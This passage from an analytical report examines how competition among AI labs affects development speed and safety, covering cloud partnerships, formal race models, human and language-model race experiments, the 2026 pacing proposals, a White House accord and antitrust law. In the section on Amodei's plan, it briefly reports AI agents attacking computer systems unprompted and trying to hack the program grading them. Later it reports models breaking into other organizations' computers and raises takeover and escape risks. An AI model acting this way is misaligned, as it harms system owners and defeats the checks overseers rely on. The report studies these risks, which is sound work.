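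The same shortage limits the effect of foreclosure on the field's overall pace, because another customer will use the chips that lab B is denied. Overall progress slows if that customer uses them less productively than lab B would have, but it could speed up if the chips go to lab A and lab A is the better lab. Lab B may also find another supplier, as xAI did when it rented from Oracle and then built its own data center.

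Some startups could not get GPUs in 2023. This is consistent with foreclosure but does not prove it, because a cloud company without a stake in any lab would also prefer customers who sign long contracts, which reduce its risk. To show foreclosure, investigators would need cases in which a supplier turned away a lab that offered terms as good as those it accepted from others. FTC staff published no such cases and said it was unclear whether the company that had turned startups away was still short of GPUs.

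Restrictions on OpenAI's models are better documented. For years, companies could not buy access to OpenAI's API through Amazon's or Google's cloud. This helped Microsoft, but it also gave Amazon a stronger reason to finance another leading lab. The restriction may have increased the number of strong labs while reducing customers' choice on each cloud.

### The reply that partnerships finance challengers

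Cloud companies say the deals increase competition. Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce resources and help them release models faster and more widely.

Google's position in 2019 makes this reply plausible. It already had two leading AI labs, its own chips, huge data centers and the profits of its search business. A startup with little to sell could not match those resources from its own revenue. Microsoft's money and computing power helped OpenAI compete with Google, and Amazon's did the same for Anthropic. If authorities had banned such investments at the start, Google might have faced fewer strong rivals in 2026.

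But this argument is stronger for the supply of money and chips than for the other contract terms. Anthropic grew without giving any cloud company exclusivity, which suggests that exclusivity was not essential by 2023. It may have been essential in 2019, when few suppliers would have built an unusual and expensive machine for OpenAI. FTC staff could not tell whether the labs would have received the same compute and capital without accepting the other terms.

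Google's investment in Anthropic also doesn't fit the reply well. It strengthened a competitor to Gemini, but it gave Google a share of the profits if customers preferred Claude. That was one reason the Justice Department originally proposed forcing Google to sell its stake. Anthropic objected to a forced sale, which is evidence that it valued the money, though a company that wants a high share price would oppose the sale of a large block of its shares anyway.

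### Evidence on innovation

Neither side has shown how the partnerships changed the pace of innovation. Most of the evidence is about who gets chips, customers and profits, and those can shift between companies without affecting how fast models improve. For example, if a customer spending $100 million on OpenAI's models moves from Azure to Amazon, Microsoft is worse off, but OpenAI may have the same revenue for research as before.

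UK and German officials ended their merger reviews once they found that they had no jurisdiction, before considering how the partnerships affected the pace of development. If the UK reviews had continued, officials would have had to decide whether a deal substantially reduced competition, which can include competition to develop better products.

The most specific evidence of faster progress is one company's statement to the FTC that designing chips with a lab had improved the chips' performance for the price. If a chip does more work for the same money, every lab that rents it can run more experiments. But FTC staff removed the figure for the improvement, and the estimate came from a participant in the project.

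Sharing a lab's technology with its cloud partner could help the partner reach the frontier sooner, but it could also weaken the lab's incentive to develop new models. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month until a competitor catches up. With an eight-month lead, it makes a profit of $3 billion. If its cloud partner learns enough from the model to catch up in four months, the lab loses $1 billion and may not finance the next model. One company's documents mentioned the risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research, but the published extracts do not show that any lab cut its research for this reason.

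Investigators could learn more from records of chip requests. They could compare how long partners and other developers of similar size waited for capacity in 2023, then check whose training runs were delayed and by how much. In its orders, the FTC asked about willingness to supply other companies, but its staff published no waiting times.

A separate FTC investigation of Microsoft, which began in late 2024, may bear more directly on the pace of development. It covers the company's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that investigators were also examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. To show that the cut slowed innovation, they would have to establish that Microsoft's researchers would have achieved more with the money and chips than OpenAI did.

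## Models and experiments on whether more rivals means more speed

Historical cases cannot isolate the effect of one more rival on the pace of AI development, because other conditions have always changed along with the number of leading labs. Researchers have therefore used formal models and laboratory games. In most of the models, an extra lab makes the others hurry, but modest changes to the assumptions can weaken or reverse that result.

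### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model from which much of the later work starts. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

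Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, and with n equal teams it wins one time in n. An extra rival therefore lowers the expected cost of cutting corners without changing the benefit. The two balance when

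safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. The winner is also faster with five teams, partly because safety is lower and partly because the best of five random capabilities is usually higher than the best of two.

These results change with what the teams know about each other. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5. A team can gain a lot of speed by skimping on safety when μ is 1, but capability matters much more when μ is 5.

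| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make a disaster less likely in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters most. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

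In the model, labs also race less when they share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every lab to donate part of any enormous profits. If the labs pledged half, and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall by half. For two labs that know each other's capabilities, with μ and initial enmity both at 1, this would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent.

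Owning shares in a rival should have a similar but weaker effect. If each of those two labs owned 14 percent of the other, about the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, the same formula gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. Anthropic owns none of Google, so the effect of the real stake is one-sided.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When they split the same total resources among more firms, the industry spent a larger share on speed. They also found a critical number of firms above which every firm keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race.

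For example, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm 12, and that each outcome has a 50 percent chance. The winner loses 1 on average. A firm that stays out while others race loses 6 on average, because it bears the risk with no chance of the prize. If it enters with a one-in-three chance of winning, its average loss falls to about 4.3.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that cloud partnerships speed up development. The effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of them on safety.

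### Three labs in 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much competition speeds labs up. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

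A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each dangerous stage better prepared but also spends longer in it. The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value at the end of the period. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

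Gan asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. He measures the benefit as a fall in cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together. (A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) The lab's reasoning has three parts:

1. If one lab delays by a month, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three delayed.
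2. The lab that delays loses 0.25 percent of its expected value by getting its money later, and another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize.
3. It therefore delays only if its third of the reduction is worth at least 2.75 percent, which means that a month's delay by all three labs would have to cut the hazard by about 8.3 percent.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses ground. The labs give up only the 0.25 percent, so they should keep slowing down until another month of delay cuts the hazard by no more than that.

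| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The model produces the 69-month figure, but the 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research.

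That figure depends on compute doubling every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months, a lab would have about 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so even 0.06 percent of it would exceed the lab's entire original supply. A lab that had almost stopped research would probably not keep ordering chips at that rate. If all the labs bought fewer chips, the common rule would delay progress by more than Gan calculates.

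### How much of the gap comes from the contest

In Gan's model, labs race because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its own speed does to its rivals, an effect economists call an externality.

A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the drop. If he removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the drop. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that ignores most of the harm it causes responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

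| Contest's share of the gap | If racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing brings a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the externality is therefore slightly more important on average. If the risk is below about 12 percent, Gan cannot make the model produce labs that spend half their compute on research, because the labs would spend more than that even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of the risk from AI of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff, so the figure comparable to Gan's would be higher. Still, someone who considers catastrophe unlikely has little reason to accept Gan's division between the two forces.

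### What an extra lab changes

In the main version of Gan's model, each new lab makes the others race harder:

| Number of labs | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

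With more labs, each is responsible for a smaller part of the total risk, so a lab that slows down alone reduces that risk by less. Each lab also starts with a smaller chance of winning the prize and can increase it at the expense of more rivals. Adding a fifth lab doesn't change the results in this table because the other four are already at the maximum.

The result depends on Gan's odd assumption that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, so four labs together are no more dangerous than three unless they speed up. He also tried a version in which every lab adds its own fixed hazard. His formula for that version puts the cut needed to justify a month's delay at 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. A fourth lab would then make each of the others slightly more cautious.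 In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab, because more labs are doing dangerous research.

The number of labs also matters less if they publish what they learn. When every lab in the model releases its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each slows to the pace of the common rule. Real labs keep most of their methods secret, but quick imitation, as with DeepSeek's R1, should weaken the race in the same way.

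Some rivals also matter more than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of up to 1,024 developers that copy successful strategies. In a short race where unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe development was better for everyone if the risk of disaster was above 33 percent, but unsafe development still spread at any risk up to 78 percent. This was the result when every developer competed with all the others or with the same number of neighbors. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by influencing a few central companies.

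Rivalry can delay a product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that companies may rush to deploy AI when being first is valuable, but may also wait for a competitor to discover the dangers at its own expense. A rush is more likely when the companies use similar technology.

### What a supply deal could do to the 18 months

Gan's model includes a formula for how long the period lasts, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of a change in compute. He assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed therefore doubles every 12. If a lab spends x percent of its compute on research, the length of the period in months, T, satisfies

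2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50, the right side is 2.83 and T is 18. If the lab halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root becomes 1.41, the right side rises to 3.59, and T is 22.1. Halving the share delays the lab by only about four months because its compute keeps growing while it works.

Gan does not vary compute growth in this calculation, but his equations allow it. Suppose that compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, and the lab still spends half of it on research. Research speed then doubles every 24 months. The total amount of research needed stays the same, so

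24 × (2^(T/24) − 1) = 12 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

This gives a T of about 22.5. Slower growth in compute would therefore delay the lab about as much as giving up half its research. The other figures in this table, apart from the starting point of 18 months, also come from applying Gan's equations to cases he does not report:

| Change in the lab's compute | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| None (doubles every six months) | 18.0 months |
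| Twice as much at the start | 14.4 months |
| Half as much at the start | 22.1 months |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 20.8 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months |
| Does not grow | 31.7 months |

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is roughly OpenAI's recent rate. The total computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. A supply deal that let a lab keep growing at OpenAI's rate instead of the industry's would therefore save it almost three months. If the deal only gave the lab chips that a rival would otherwise have used, the rival would lose time.

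These calculations hold the lab's research share at 50 percent, but a lab can change that share. If its compute doubled only every 12 months, it could get back to 18 months by raising the research share to about 90 percent, which would leave about 10 percent for customers.

In Gan's full model, a lab that received twice as much compute at the start would cut its research share to 25 percent and still take 18 months. The lab already has as much research compute as it wants, because it earns nothing from customers during the period and could move the chips that serve them to research at any time. Real labs need that income. OpenAI's complaints about Microsoft in 2024 suggest that it wanted more compute than it had, so a supply deal would probably speed up a real lab more than one in Gan's model.

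### When two labs hold back

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

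Labs that can watch each other and respond may do better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two labs that can change speed at any moment. The maximum speed is 1, and safety research advances at a steady speed, g, that is lower than 1. If the leading lab gets ahead of safety research, both labs risk a disaster that would end their profits. A lab's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes the risk of racing:

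| Effective hazard | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the two limits | They may either race or hold back |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can hold back, and racing at all times is no longer stable |

When both labs race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each advances faster by 1 − g. A lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, so each lab's net gain is (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk is smaller than that, both prefer to race. If its rival never slows down, a lab loses profits to that rival whether or not it races. Holding back would also give up (1 − g)α in profits, so the risk must be greater before the lab will slow down.

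For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the labs may either race or hold back, as in the stag hunt described earlier. If safety research speeds up, raising g to 0.9, and the hazard stays the same, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the labs can hold back without losing much. Raising β to 1.5 in the original example lowers the first limit to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. Fiercer competition makes restraint possible at a lower hazard, because racing together is less profitable when each lab's gains come at the other's expense.

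Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a rival can see a lab's progress only when the lab deploys a model, the lab can build up a lead before the rival reacts. Between the two limits, restraint can then last only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. As an example of such a delay, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before announcing it.

Another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a lab that stops can never start again. A lab continues if, for example, another month of progress would raise its future profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk of disaster. As the technology advances, the gain shrinks relative to the risk. If the two labs see each other's decisions immediately, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but stop no later than a lab that always believed its rival was about to stop.

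When monitoring is slow, it is possible that neither lab ever stops, in which case disaster is certain. Both labs also race until disaster if each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each lab to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh usually find that it makes a race safer. In Armstrong's model the teams choose once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the labs choose repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish a breach. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether labs have time to respond to what they learn.

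### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race for points in the role of competing companies. They analyzed decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points.

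The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The leader won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. They also expected people who liked gambling to take more risks in the game, but a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

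The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe each get 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs. The chance of a setback is 7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group, so the expected reward is 103 points in the first and 99 in the second. Choosing Unsafe once is therefore very profitable in both groups, at least if the opponent doesn't also choose it.

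The result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The strongest influence was the opponent's last move. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The effect of position was less certain. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would take a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a version that left out the participant's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

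The effect also seems to reverse for participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe. They played Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. People clearly matched their opponents' risks, but the evidence that falling behind made them reckless is weak.

All the games had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a third. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a catastrophe at one lab destroys the others too.

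### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to AI models and added versions with three to five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven AI models compared with them ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

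The researchers tested two small OpenAI models in the larger games. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in about 25 percent of its decisions, compared with 17 percent in the first five rounds against one opponent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in about 84 percent, compared with 54 percent. The higher rates may reflect the larger number of rivals, but the larger games also used different payoffs, and the rates did not rise steadily from three players to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

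GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the human study suggested. It did so 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. The pattern reversed when the researchers included a sentence in the instructions describing its company's executive as a risk-taker. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last, so that sentence affected its choices more than its position in the race did.

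Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, could recall the game's rules and work out the expected payoff. It got the rules right 97 percent of the time but the payoff only 17 percent of the time. The researchers did not give the newer models this test, and those may have done much better. Even so, the newer models' choices are weak evidence of how the managers of an AI lab would behave.

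Fernández Domingos and Han had also built an evolutionary model of their experiment, but its main setting did not match how people played. In that setting, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed it, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. The human players showed no such drop. The model fits their behavior only if its simulated players choose with a lot of randomness.

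### Predictions that real labs could test

Most of these models leave out the cloud companies. They assume that labs' compute is fixed or grows at a fixed rate, with no supplier deciding whether to sell them more. *The AI investment race* (2026), the BIS model mentioned earlier, comes closer because its companies compete by investing. If it is right, an extra rival could speed up labs in two ways, by making each devote more of its compute to research and by making suppliers build more data centers.

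Gan also assumes that the labs are identical and that fear of catastrophe is the main reason to slow down. Real labs may slow down because they run out of money or good ideas. But his assumption that racing labs spend half their compute on research is close to Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The departure of a lab would be a useful test. If xAI, whose owner already rents chips to its rivals, stopped building frontier models, the main version of Gan's model implies that the remaining labs would devote the same share of their compute to research, or a smaller one. The version in which each lab adds its own hazard implies that they might devote slightly more if five labs became four. Researchers could compare Epoch AI's estimates before and after, though they would need to allow for the extra chips the other labs received.

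Researchers could also check whether labs test new models for less time when they have fallen behind. They would need to know when each lab finished training a model, how long its safety tests lasted and where the lab ranked at the time. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 soon after Google's Gemini 3 fits the prediction, but one disputed case is not enough to confirm it.

Moonshot forecasts that its major releases will take at least twice as long without overseas chips, and the outcome may soon provide evidence about how strongly speed depends on compute. In Gan's formula, a lab that lost half its compute would take only 23 percent longer, and it would have to lose about 93 percent to take twice as long. The gap between releases is not the same as the period Gan studies, and Moonshot has not published how much of its compute is abroad. But if it loses about half and Kimi K4 arrives six months late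 as a result, compute and the deals that supply it matter much more than Gan assumes.

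## Proposals to slow down and the White House accord of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of their industry. The statement said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who studied scaling laws at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

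The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures by July 29 and described the statement as a call for a slower pace, which is more than the employees had requested. They are good witnesses to the pressure because they see plans and deadlines that outsiders have to guess at, but they did not estimate how much faster it makes them work.

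### Amodei's plan

On September 12 Dario Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

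This was a change of mind. In an essay that January, Amodei had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would simply carry on. In September he argued that extra time had become more useful. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, but current ones are full of lessons, and he thought that another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. That explains why he now wants the time. It does not answer his own earlier objection about authoritarian countries, which he left to the last of three steps:

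1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in a form that each side can verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators could tell a lab's rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, but they would not slow it down themselves. Assuring rivals in this way may be enough if the race is a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for breaking the promise, which only the later steps could provide.

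### The other labs' support and its conditions

Sam Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day, Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Altman supported pacing and more cooperation across the industry, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Days earlier, the company had called for mandatory national safety requirements. Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

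Any of these labs could have slowed down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists several reasons they had not, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and a White House that did not want to lose its edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public. Altman later said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu, 2026).

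One would expect labs that feel trapped in a race to offer conditional support, but such support requires nothing of them until the condition is met. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in July he announced xAI. A joint slowdown can also benefit the leading labs commercially. If every lab halves its pace, a lead of two months' progress takes four months to close. OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest models in early September. Their executives may still be sincere, but a lab that offered to give up its lead would be more convincing.

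Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs buy to go faster, opposed slowing down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "Run as fast as you can" from a Guardian report.

### The White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in the race, drafted the accord that followed. He discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and then with Huang. Before a White House lunch on September 29, he sent a draft to the other guests, and Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

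President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
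|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams that train and run models | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls from outside |
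| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that problems are fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord has no penalties or timetable. None of its four requirements limits how fast companies develop AI, so a lab could meet them all while doubling the compute it uses for its next model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about 10 people to watch over it. He also promised that the government would not limit AI development (Associated Press, 2026).

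The controls could still delay a particular model. On the day of the lunch, as Basu noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns. Months later, the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who are independent of the executives, and those directors could insist on a fix before release. They might not do so if a rival's launch were a week away.

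Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. All six companies accepted duties that would not make them fall behind the others, and Huang could sign because the accord gave nobody a reason to buy fewer chips. Rivalry may not explain why the accord lacked a speed limit. Zuckerberg was writing for a president who opposed limits, so labs that were eager to slow down could have produced the same document.

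### Microsoft and Amazon

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chairman, attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have explained why or taken a public position on pacing. They may have declined because their own models are less advanced than those of most signatories, but Nvidia signed, and it too is mainly a supplier. They do not object to voluntary promises in general, since both joined the safety commitments that the Biden White House collected in July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

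Their absence matters less for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the labs' own promises cover those models on any company's chips. But it leaves Microsoft's new superintelligence team outside the accord, and it means the two largest cloud companies have made no promise under the accord about how they would respond if a customer ignored it.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Well before the accord, labs had safety rules that took their rivals' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

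Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer, stating that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month has no explicit exception for rivals, but its definition of the highest risk level has a similar effect. That level applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model may fall below it if a competitor's product already offers the same help.

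Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A later version allowed weaker safeguards if a reckless competitor was about to reach the same abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with a narrower one, to delay development when the risk of catastrophe is significant and Anthropic has a clear lead. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

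The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one lab's model, a second lab protects few people by refusing to release its own. The argument fails for models that might escape control, because each one is a separate danger. If every model released without proper safeguards had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, four such models would bring the risk to almost 8 percent. A lab that relaxed its rules because three others already had would still add to the total risk.

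These clauses can also spread one lab's carelessness to the rest. If one lab drops a safeguard, a second may follow, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's conditions make this harder, though OpenAI decides whether they have been met. No lab is publicly known to have relaxed a safeguard under such a clause. Still, the clauses are the clearest written evidence that labs' caution depends on what rivals do. They concern safeguards, so they do not show that a lab buys more compute because a rival has.

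### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to delay better models looks much like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

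Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have protected the public, the labs would be holding one back for the public's safety, but American courts may not accept that distinction. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress. Trump's signature would not protect the labs either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not excuse a price agreement by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. Even if the Justice Department chose not to sue, private customers could still sue for three times their losses.

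Even a company that publicly offers to slow down if others do takes some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to propose, in effect, a truce on prices with its only competitor.

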